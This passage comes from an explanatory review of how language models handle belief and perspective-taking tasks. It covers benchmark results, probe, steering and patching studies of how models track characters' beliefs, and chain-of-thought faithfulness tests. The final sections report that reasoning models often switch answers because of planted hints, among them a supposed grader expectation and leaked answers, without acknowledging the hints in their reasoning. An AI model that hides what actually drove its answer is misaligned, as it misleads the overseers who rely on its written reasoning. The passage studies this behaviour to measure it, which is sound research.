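| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 60.7% / 54.7% | 82.2% / 79.2% | 79.7% / 80.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 69.4% / 54.9% | 78.2% / 74.9% | 76.3% / 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 55.8% / 48.1% | 70.5% / 64.8% | 67.4% / 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 58.6% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 71.4% | 75.4% / 77.5% |

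In every pair, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, though some of the differences were tiny. Results on HiToM were mixed. When the researchers varied o3's reasoning effort, its accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest, but barely changed on ToMBench and ToMATO.

The order of the belief also matters, as the HiToM scores for four of the models show. An order-0 question is about where the object really is.

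| Order of belief | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 76.2% | 69.2% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 60.8% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 46.7% |

R1 scored higher than V3 on first-order beliefs but far lower on third- and fourth-order beliefs. But o3 scored higher than GPT-4o at every order, so not all reasoning models share R1's weakness on higher-order beliefs.

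Removing the answer options also changed accuracy on HiToM, a multiple-choice test in which one question lists 15 containers. R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with it off. Gong and colleagues found that the reasoning models often tried to justify one of the options instead of following the events of the story.

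### Whether long answers were cut off

Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms performance on difficult belief questions. Their main evidence is that wrong answers tend to be long. But they also limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens where they could. If a model reached the limit while still reasoning, it could not have given an answer, and the question would normally count as wrong.

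The answer lengths fit this explanation. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where the 2,048-token limit would have cut them off. English text has roughly four or five characters per token, so 2,048 tokens come to between about 8,200 and 10,200 characters.

A cut-off could explain several of the other results:

- Higher-order questions take longer to work through, so R1 would run out of space more often on them.
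- Removing 15 options leaves a model with less to discuss.
- When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. A forced answer can be right, while an unfinished one can't.
- Qwen3-32B did best on HiToM when they forced an answer after 2,000 tokens, just short of the limit.

The 2,048-token output limit may explain the fall in o3's score. Hidden reasoning normally counts toward OpenAI's output limits for its reasoning models, so the limit would affect the highest effort setting most. It is unclear whether the limit applied to o3.

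The length limit is less likely to explain everything. R1's wrong answers on ToMATO are more spread out in length, yet it still did worse there than V3. Kim and colleagues also found that reasoning models wrote more when they were wrong on the reworded ToMi stories, but not on the stories about searching a home. Long answers can cause failure, but they can also be a sign that the question was hard. A rerun with a much higher limit would show how much of the effect is real. Until then, the HiToM results are weak evidence that thinking for longer makes a model worse at perspective-taking.

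### Altered stories

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because models might have seen the originals in training. They asked 14 questions and graded both the answer and the explanation, giving half marks when the reasoning was partly correct or when a model corrected itself after being asked why.

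Claude scored 10 out of 14 with its thinking mode on and 7 with it off. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and R1 and Grok 3 mini each scored 9. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, as GPT-3.5 had done with Sam's popcorn. When asked why, it changed its answer because Jake had put the toys there.

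De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. That fits the shoe-box example, but a difference of three points on 14 hand-graded questions is limited evidence. On easier tests, such as stories about lies and jokes, Claude did about equally well in both modes.

No model got full marks on any question about two of the alterations, one where the containers are transparent and one where the object sits on top of the containers, so a character who comes back can see where it is. De Haan and colleagues suggest these stories are hard for models because they require picturing the scene. Similar alterations also gave people trouble in Strachan and colleagues' study, and there is no human score for the new stories.

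### Why the studies disagree

The two studies test different skills. An altered story is short and usually concerns one person's belief about one object. It is hard because the model has to notice that a familiar plot has changed, and writing out the events gives it another chance to notice. HiToM is hard because the model has to follow many events and nested beliefs, so its reasoning is much longer and it has more chances to lose track or run out of space. On first-order HiToM questions, all the reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts, which agrees with the results on altered stories.

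The answer format also differs. De Haan and colleagues asked for open answers and read the explanations, so their models had no list of containers to search through. On HiToM, R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better without such a list.

Another difference is the baseline that reasoning models are compared with. As further support, de Haan and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' ThoughtTracing study, in which o1 at high effort passed 37.9% of FANToM's strictest tests and GPT-4o passed 11.1%. But in the same study, GPT-4o passed 40.7% when given a simple step-by-step prompt. Reasoning models can therefore look much better than an ordinary model that answers immediately, but no better than the same model when it is prompted to work step by step.

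A model's written reasoning sometimes includes perspective-taking that the prompt didn't ask for. When Claude was asked what Ama thought Matthias believed, the summary of its reasoning separated the facts given in the story from what another character, Hannah, believed about Ama. If the answer depended on that reasoning, this is better evidence of unprompted perspective-taking than a gain from SimToM or PICTURE.

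Models can write the same kind of text and still answer wrongly. In one of the altered stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. Claude wrote that Adu didn't know Lin had moved it, called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest.

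## Locating a character's belief inside the model

As Claude's answer about Adu showed, a model's text doesn't reliably show what the model has worked out about a character. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the activations instead. They have found computations that depend on what a character saw, but much of the mechanism works almost the same way for photographs and copied data.

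### Probes, steering and patching

A probe gives the weakest evidence. Researchers run a model on many stories, record its activations and train the probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them what a character believes. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain information about the belief, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

Steering, as with the "think" direction, tests whether adding a direction to the model's activations can affect its answer. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction, because the altered activations may be unlike any the model produces by itself.

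Patching gives stronger evidence because the activations come from the model's own runs. Researchers run the model on two stories that differ in only one respect, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the answer changes, this shows that the component carried information about that difference.

Sahin and colleagues used some pairs of stories with the same right answer. In the story that supplies the activations, a food truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while Alice is away, so she would look for it on Juniper Lane. In the story that receives them, she watches the truck move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so she would again look on Juniper Lane. A component that only passes on the answer should therefore have no effect. But a component that signals that Alice's belief is out of date should push the answer towards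 Elm Avenue, where the truck started in the second story.

To measure this push, they used logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If L is a logit in the normal run and L′ is the same logit after patching,

score = [L′(Elm) − L′(Juniper)] − [L(Elm) − L(Juniper)].

Suppose patching one attention head raises the logit for Elm Avenue from 14 to 16 and lowers the logit for Juniper Lane from 18 to 17. The score is (16 − 17) − (14 − 18) = 3. The model still favours Juniper Lane, but Elm Avenue's share of the two places' combined probability has risen from 2% to 27%. A head with no effect scores 0. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the strongest head averaged about 5.4 on belief stories of this kind.

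### Reading what Noor believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using stories from BigToM. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement follows each story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For each attention head, one probe was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether it was true from Noor's point of view.

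Many heads carried accurate information about what was true. For Noor's view, most heads did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. A probe could not reach that score by detecting only whether the statement was true, because Noor's view matches the truth in only one of the two versions. Detecting only whether she saw the swap would not be enough either, because her view depends on both facts. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it cannot combine two separate signals in the way required. The activations must already have contained some combination of them.

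Mistral's own answers were less accurate. It got 95% of true-belief questions right but only 33% of false-belief ones, an average of 64%. This is some evidence that a model can represent a character's viewpoint and fail to use it, which is one possible explanation of the SimpleToM results. The evidence is not conclusive, because the probes learned from labelled examples how to extract Noor's view, and the model itself may have no way to do the same.

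Zhu and colleagues then steered the model along directions taken from the probes, and did the same with DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The table shows the percentage of belief questions answered correctly. "Both" means that the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly.

| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
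|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "Noor believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "Noor believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering with the direction for Noor's belief alone had almost no effect on Mistral, even though a probe could read her belief from the same heads. The combined direction in the last row nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions. In DeepSeek, the same kind of direction raised accuracy on false belief by 27 points but raised the share of stories right in both versions by only one point, less than a random direction did. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to treat Noor as mistaken.

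### How prompt wording disturbs the probes

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer et al., 2024) extended this work to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. Information about what was true generally appeared in the first layers, and information about the character's belief in the middle ones. The probes were more accurate on larger models. Further training after pretraining also raised their accuracy, especially in small models.

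A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can find patterns unrelated to belief. As a check, the researchers shuffled the labels, and the probes then did no better than guessing. The probes also kept most of their accuracy when the researchers reduced the activations to a few main components, so they had found some real structure.

They then changed the prompts in four ways:

- adding ten random tokens to the statement
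- adding an irrelevant statement from another story
- specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story
- stating what Noor believed at the start

They expected the first two changes to make the probes less accurate and the other two to make them more accurate. They found that even changes that preserve the meaning could reduce accuracy on the character's belief. Ten stray tokens would not make a reader lose track of what Noor saw. Testers should therefore try several wordings before concluding from a probe that a model does or doesn't represent a belief.

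Bortoletto and colleagues also improved performance by steering, using the average difference between activations for contrasting examples. Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, applied this method to Gemma-3-4B, raising its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM scenarios from 32.5% to 46.7%. Their probes for emotional processing also became more active, and they concluded that success on these tasks depends on emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning. But the questions have two options, so the steered model still did worse than guessing, and its improvement is weak evidence of how a model succeeds.

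### Looking up who filled which cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to identify the steps that lead Llama 3 70B to an answer. Probes and steering do not reveal these steps. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt includes the rule that characters know only about actions they perform or observe. If a character has no belief about a container, the right answer is "unknown".

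The model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee come second. The model uses these labels in what the researchers call a lookback. It stores one copy of a label next to some information in the story and another at a later token, where the information may be useful. Attention heads match the two copies and retrieve the information. A cloakroom works in a similar way, with one copy of a number on the coat and another on the owner's ticket.

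The model uses two lookbacks to answer a question about Bob's bottle. In the first, it copies the labels "first character" and "first container" to the word "beer". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies the same labels to the last token of the prompt. Because the labels match, the model retrieves another label, "first drink". In the second lookback, it uses that label to find the word "beer" itself.

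| What the activations contain | At which token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the characters and containers | Their own names | 20–34 |
| The same labels, attached to a drink | The drink | 33–38 |
| The label of the right drink | The last token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | The last token | After 56 |

The clearest evidence for these steps comes from patching the last token. Suppose the question is about Carla's cup, so the right answer is coffee, the second drink in the story. The researchers replace the last token's activations with those from another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Patching after layer 56 makes the model answer "tea", so by then the activations contain the drink itself. Patching between layers 34 and 52 makes it answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer to both questions. That makes sense if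 the activations at this stage mean "the first drink", and the model then looks up the first drink in the story it is reading.

To test how the model binds drinks to characters, they reversed the order of the story's two sentences and patched the activations of each drink from the new version into the original. The word "beer" stayed the same but now carried the labels for the second character and container, and the model gave the wrong drink. They also changed the labels on the characters and containers, which had little effect because the copy at the drinks and the copy used by the question both changed and still matched. When they held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the copy used by the question changed, the model switched to the other drink.

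Each character fills a different container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so a character either has a true belief about a container or knows nothing about it. A model can answer these questions by tracking who filled which container, without representing any false beliefs.

### When one character can see another

Perspective-taking matters more in the second version of the stories, which adds sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model adds a third lookback. It creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy at that sentence and passes another to the tokens that follow. Matching the two copies gives the model information about what Bob observed.

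To test this, they patched in activations from a story in which one character could see the other's actions. A patch worked if it changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked from layer 10 to layer 23, and patching the question worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. A lookup that needs two matching copies would produce this pattern.

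The researchers could not establish exactly what the third lookback fetches, but it is probably the label of the character being watched. The patch became less effective when they prevented the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences. That result fits this explanation, but with only two characters, it also fits others.

Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results. Of the 15 models tested, only these two and Llama 3 70B scored above 80% on both versions of the stories, so the evidence for the mechanism comes from models that are good at this task. None of the three models consistently solved stories with three characters who could see one another's actions.

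Patching BigToM stories, which include false beliefs, had similar effects in Llama 3 70B to patching the Bob and Carla stories, and at similar layers, but the directions that carried the labels were very different. The model seems to follow the same procedure in both sets while encoding the information differently. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they could not repeat all their experiments on BigToM.

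### One store for the value and a separate selector

When a character has a false belief about an object, a model has to keep the believed value separate from the real one. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied this with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

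Their version of patching replaces only part of the activations at a token. A search finds a small set of directions, called a subspace, and swapping just that part of the activations between two prompts changes the answer. They tested it on models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families.

At the colour words, they found a subspace that stores the value "blue" without marking it as Anna's belief. A subspace trained to control answers about her belief also controlled answers about reality, and one trained on answers about reality also controlled answers about her belief. On average, each subspace controlled the other kind of answer 95% as strongly as its own in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% as strongly in Mistral 7B and 87% as strongly in OLMo 2 7B.

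Yet when they trained a probe on the same words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it distinguished perfectly between colours that belonged to the belief and colours that belonged to reality. The activations contained this distinction, but the part of them that controlled the answer did not. A researcher who used only the probe could easily have concluded that the model keeps beliefs and reality separate at the colour words.

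The separation happens at the last token of the question, where a different subspace selects which stored value the model will give. To show this, the researchers took that subspace's activations from a prompt about another object and colour, such as a hat that Ben believes is green. They patched them into the question "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the true colour. The answer changed in every case to blue, the believed colour of the cup, and never to green. The patched activations therefore made the model report the belief but did not carry the believed colour.

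A second selector does the same for reality, and the two are largely separate. In the three main models, using the wrong selector produced at most 16% of the right one's effect. The researchers also removed each selector from ordinary runs, without patching anything in. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. These results make it much more likely that the model normally relies on these selectors. However, one check failed on the Qwen models, where adding the belief selector to a question that already asked about belief sometimes disrupted the answer.

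In these prompts, the text states Anna's belief, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what she saw. Steele and colleagues also used stories in which it does:

> Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is

When Qwen2.5 and Mistral had to infer Carol's belief, changing which painter she saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw whom almost never changed the answer. The models still store stated and inferred beliefs largely in the same place. In the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, a subspace trained on one kind of belief had 74% to 97% as much control over the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, transfer was 89% from inferred to stated beliefs but only 47% from stated to inferred, so this model may add something when it infers a belief.

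A companion study by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, extends the comparison to paintings, films, dreams, past times and hypothetical situations. In a typical prompt, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. Selectors trained on one kind of situation also worked on others, and belief did not stand out from the rest. Average transfer was between 71% and 89%, depending on the model.

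That result concerns stated beliefs in three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B. These are the same three models that failed the story about Carol in the belief study, mostly because they favoured the last colour mentioned. The companion study therefore shows that a model can use the same selector for "Anna believes" and "in the painting", but it cannot show how a model handles a belief it has to work out from what someone saw.

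### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues compared belief stories, which require the model to work out what Alice saw, with photograph stories and Python prompts. Deborah Zaitchik devised the photograph comparison in 1990 to test children. Someone who understands that information can be outdated, but doesn't understand minds, should pass the photograph version and fail the belief version.

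In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, patching revealed two groups of attention heads. One group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, responds to a mismatch between Alice's belief and the current state of the world. The other, in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. Only five heads were in both groups for the belief stories. When a pair of stories differed in both the mismatch and the answer, the sum of each head's separate scores had a correlation of 0.98 with its combined effect. Gemma 2 27B showed the same division.

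The researchers correlated the patching scores of all 1,920 heads between each pair of subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads had the same pattern of effects in both. For the mismatch, the correlation was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.90 between beliefs and Python, and 0.85 between photographs and Python. Only 49 heads had a statistically significant effect on the belief stories, so these correlations mainly show that the same few dozen heads matter in all three subjects.

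Two heads can both have an effect while carrying different signals, so the researchers also tested whether directions calculated from one subject could steer the model on another. They selected 22 mismatch heads using the belief stories and changed their outputs along directions calculated from each subject. On the belief stories, these changes shifted the difference between the two answers' logits by 20.9 with directions from beliefs, 23.2 with directions from photographs and 15.6 with directions from Python. The table shows each effect as a percentage of the effect produced by the tested subject's own directions.

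| Source of the directions | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

Shuffling the directions among the heads removed almost all of the effect, so disturbing the heads arbitrarily is not enough to produce it. Directions from Python work well on beliefs, but directions from beliefs have only about a third of the usual effect on Python. The heads evidently carry some information that is common to all three subjects and some that depends on the subject.

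The mismatch signal seems to direct the retrieval heads to either the old or the current location. When the researchers added it to true-belief stories, the retrieval heads attended more to the old location than to the current one. Accuracy fell from 93% to 64%, but stayed at 78% or higher when they added the comparison directions instead. Removing the signal from false-belief stories shifted attention to the current location, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, about as much as with the comparison directions. The model must have had other ways of reaching the right answer in those stories.

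The Python programs also helped clarify what the heads detect. In one test, a program copied a list, changed one element of the original and then queried an element of the copy. The heads' outputs depended on whether the program queried the copy, and hardly at all on whether that element had changed in the original. If the same is true of beliefs, the heads may detect that Alice missed something even when what she missed has no bearing on the question. One could test this with a story in which Alice misses the truck's move, followed by a question about what food the truck sells.

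### How much of this is specific to minds

These results make it unlikely that the models are simply recalling the Sally story. A model that had only memorised such stories would not be expected to use the same heads for Python lists. The results also show that the models' answers depend on what a character saw. Changing whom Carol saw changes the answer, and so does patching the activations for the sentence about whom Bob can observe.

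The evidence that models have machinery specifically for representing minds is weaker. A model could use Prakash and colleagues' ordering labels for any question about which item goes with which. The selector that Steele and colleagues found also works for paintings, and the mismatch heads also respond to photographs and code. Brain scans of people, by contrast, usually show a difference between beliefs and photographs.

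But the model has to work out the mismatch from different facts in each kind of prompt. In a Python program, it depends on whether the code copies the list, and in a photograph story, on whether the photographer arrived before the truck moved. In a belief story, the model has to infer from the text whether Alice could see the truck, and components specific to reasoning about minds, if the model has any, might make that inference. Sahin and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, so they would have missed components that made the inference at earlier tokens.

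The visibility lookback is the best candidate for such a circuit, but it might also be general, since a model could use the same lookup to determine which events a security camera recorded. Researchers could test this by replacing "Bob can observe Carla's actions" with "The camera can record Carla's actions" and patching activations between the two versions. If the patches worked as well between Bob and the camera as between two people, the model would probably be using a general rule for which events a person observes or a device records.

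It is also unclear how a model attaches the mismatch signal to the right person. OLMo 2 13B seemed to get this wrong in its answers about Marta. Sahin and colleagues' belief stories don't test this, because only one character's belief matters in them. Prakash and colleagues' labels link information to particular characters, but no study has yet connected those labels to the mismatch heads.

A model that relies on general machinery could still be taking Alice's perspective, and the experiments suggest that these models do so in simple stories. The experiments give less reason to expect the same model to succeed when several people know different things.

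### Small stories and one-word answers

Patching has limits even when the stories are well matched. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how models read computer code, cites earlier findings that patching results can vary with the choice of prompts and measure. The study therefore treats patching as evidence that a component contributes under particular conditions, not as a complete account of how a model works.

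Patching one place at a time can also miss components that work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, when components' effects follow a cubic formula, patching them one at a time cannot detect 30% of the formula's dimensions for two components and 71.4% for five. This happened in practice with the visibility lookback, where patching between layers 24 and 31 had an effect only when it covered both places. Sahin and colleagues scored heads one at a time, although they also steered 22 of them together.

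Most of the models are open, have between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and were released in 2023 or 2024. The main exception is Llama 3.1 405B. None of the models is a reasoning model.

The stories are also much simpler than most of those in behavioural tests. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates, Prakash and colleagues used four, and Steele and colleagues mostly varied a few names, objects and colours. Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories for which the model answered correctly, so their results can explain how a model gets Bob's belief right, but not why GPT-5 expects Mary to report mould she doesn't know about.

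Finally, in the patching experiments, the model answers immediately in a word or two. If a reasoning model relied on notes it wrote before answering, its activations at the end of the story would explain only part of how it reached the answer.

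## Testing written reasoning by changing the prompt or the text

Measures based on activations could help show whether a model's written reasoning led to its answer, but companies rarely let outsiders see the activations of their best models. Three other tests need only the model's text. In the hint test, researchers add a clue to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the edit test, they change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In the consistency test, they ask for the same comparison in both orders and check whether both answers can be true. Researchers have mostly used these tests on science, general-knowledge and maths questions, not on belief stories.

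### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion, that pushed models towards a particular answer. The models' answers changed in response, but their written reasoning did not mention the features. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if a question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, a feature that left no trace in the reasoning could not change the answer.

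Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those cases acknowledge the hint in the written reasoning.

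Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions and the hint changes 200 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the score is 50/200, or 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, because there is no sign the hint affected them.

Some of the 200 answers might have changed anyway, since a model can give different answers to the same question. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction for this. It uses the answers that move to options the hint did not name, and assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options. If p is the share of answers that move to the hinted option, q the share that move to any other new option, and n the number of options, then

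corrected score = raw score / (1 − q / ((n − 2)p)), up to a maximum of 100%.

Suppose each question has four options, and 40 answers move to one of the two options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is 20 per option, so about 20 of the 200 moves to the hinted option probably happened by chance. The reasoning should explain the other 180, so the corrected score is 50/180, or about 28%.

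The correction for chance changes works less well when hints point to the right answer, because those changes are not spread evenly across the answer options. A model that got a question wrong the first time may well get it right on a second attempt without using the hint.

### How often reasoning models mention the hint

Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space alone does not explain the omissions.

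Young used the same six categories but worded the hints more explicitly. The average score across the 12 models was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token poorly predicted its score. The table shows results for the five hints that add text to the prompt, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the hint claims | Answers moved | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
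|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint always put the wrong answer in position A. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these scores because it added no text that the reasoning could mention.

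A model's overall score depends partly on which hints it follows. A model that ignores the professor but uses leaked answers will tend to score well, because models acknowledge leaked answers more often. Counting the five hints equally would lower the overall average from 69.7% to about 63%. The test also reveals little about a model that rarely follows hints, because only changed answers count.

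Testing only wrong hints may make models look more open about using hints than they are. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests should therefore include some hints that point to the right answer, on questions hard enough that the model seldom gets them right unaided.

### Deciding whether a hint was mentioned

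DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. The more explicit hints may explain part of the difference, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model. The score also depends on how a study decides what counts as a mention.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods of measuring faithfulness to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched the reasoning for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", and gave an overall score of 74.4%. The second used the same search, then had three language models vote on the cases that matched no pattern, which raised the score to 82.6%. The third had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case, which gave 69.7%.

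The largest disagreement was over the professor hint. The search with voting counted the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 97.3% of the 2,034 cases, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. In 883 cases only the search with voting counted the hint as acknowledged, and in two cases only Sonnet did.

The main reason is that the search counts any mention of the hint as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model writes "The professor suggested B, but I should check", then gives a scientific argument for B. The search would count this, but Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and it might conclude that the model had presented B as its own finding. Someone who only wants to know that the prompt contained a suspicious clue could use the search, but finding out why the model chose B requires Sonnet's judgement, which can only be inferred from the text.

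The method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the search and voting, but seventh with Sonnet. Young did not have people label the cases, so there are no human labels to check the methods against.

A judge model can agree with human labels most of the time and still miss most mentions of a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) report that their judge model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time but found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. High agreement was possible because most of the reasoning did not mention the hint. Testers should report how well a judge finds mentions, as well as how often it agrees with people.

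### The thinking text and the final answer

Reasoning models usually produce a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. In Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the measure was whether words related to the hint appeared in each. Among 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, the results were:

| Where hint-related words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
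| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss most of the mentions. The next table compares eight models, using figures from *Lie to Me*. The first two columns come from the methods described above, and the last two come from a simple word search.

| Model | Search and voting | Sonnet | Hint words in thinking | Hint words in answer |
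|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

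Sonnet gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest score, but that model almost never mentioned a hint in its answer. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned hints in most of its answers, although Sonnet often judged that its reasoning did not depend on them. Which model is more transparent depends on which text a person will read.

Young describes the gap as suppression, but the numbers don't establish that. The prompts told the models to select one option, and a short answer has little room for an explanation. The word lists in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also include common words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which a long scientific argument may contain for reasons unrelated to the hint. A fairer comparison would ask the model to explain its choice in the answer and use a judge that reads both the reasoning and the answer for real references to the hint.

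### The edit test

While the hint test checks whether the reasoning leaves something out, the edit test checks whether the answer depends on what the reasoning contains. Lanham and colleagues described four kinds of edit in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

Suppose the question is how much change Ana gets if she buys four pens at £3 each and pays with a £20 note. The model writes, "Four pens cost £12. £20 minus £12 is £8." The table shows how a tester could edit this.

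| Edit | Text given back to the model | What the edit isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "Four pens cost £12." | Whether the later steps affect the answer |
| Insert an error | "Four pens cost £14." | Whether the model uses what the step states |
| Paraphrase it | "The price of four pens is £12. Taking that from £20 leaves £8." | Whether the answer depends on the exact wording |
| Replace it with filler | A row of dots | Whether extra text helps regardless of its content |

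If researchers cut the written reasoning short, paraphrase it or replace it with filler, the model has to answer immediately. If they insert an error, the model continues reasoning from the altered step. The score is the share of answers that change. If inserting £14 changes the answer to £6, the model has used the altered step. A paraphrase shouldn't change the answer, so a change suggests that the original wording carried information a reader wouldn't notice.

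The filler edit instead replaces the written reasoning with dots, to test whether the extra passes through the model's layers help on their own. If the dots improve accuracy as much as written reasoning does, the improvement did not come from the content of the reasoning.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret when the question is easy. A model can work out that Ana gets £8 without written reasoning, or it may notice that four pens don't cost £14 and correct the error without saying so. A changed answer may not be due to the edit, because the model might have answered differently on a second run anyway. Testers should therefore rerun the unedited reasoning to see how often that happens.

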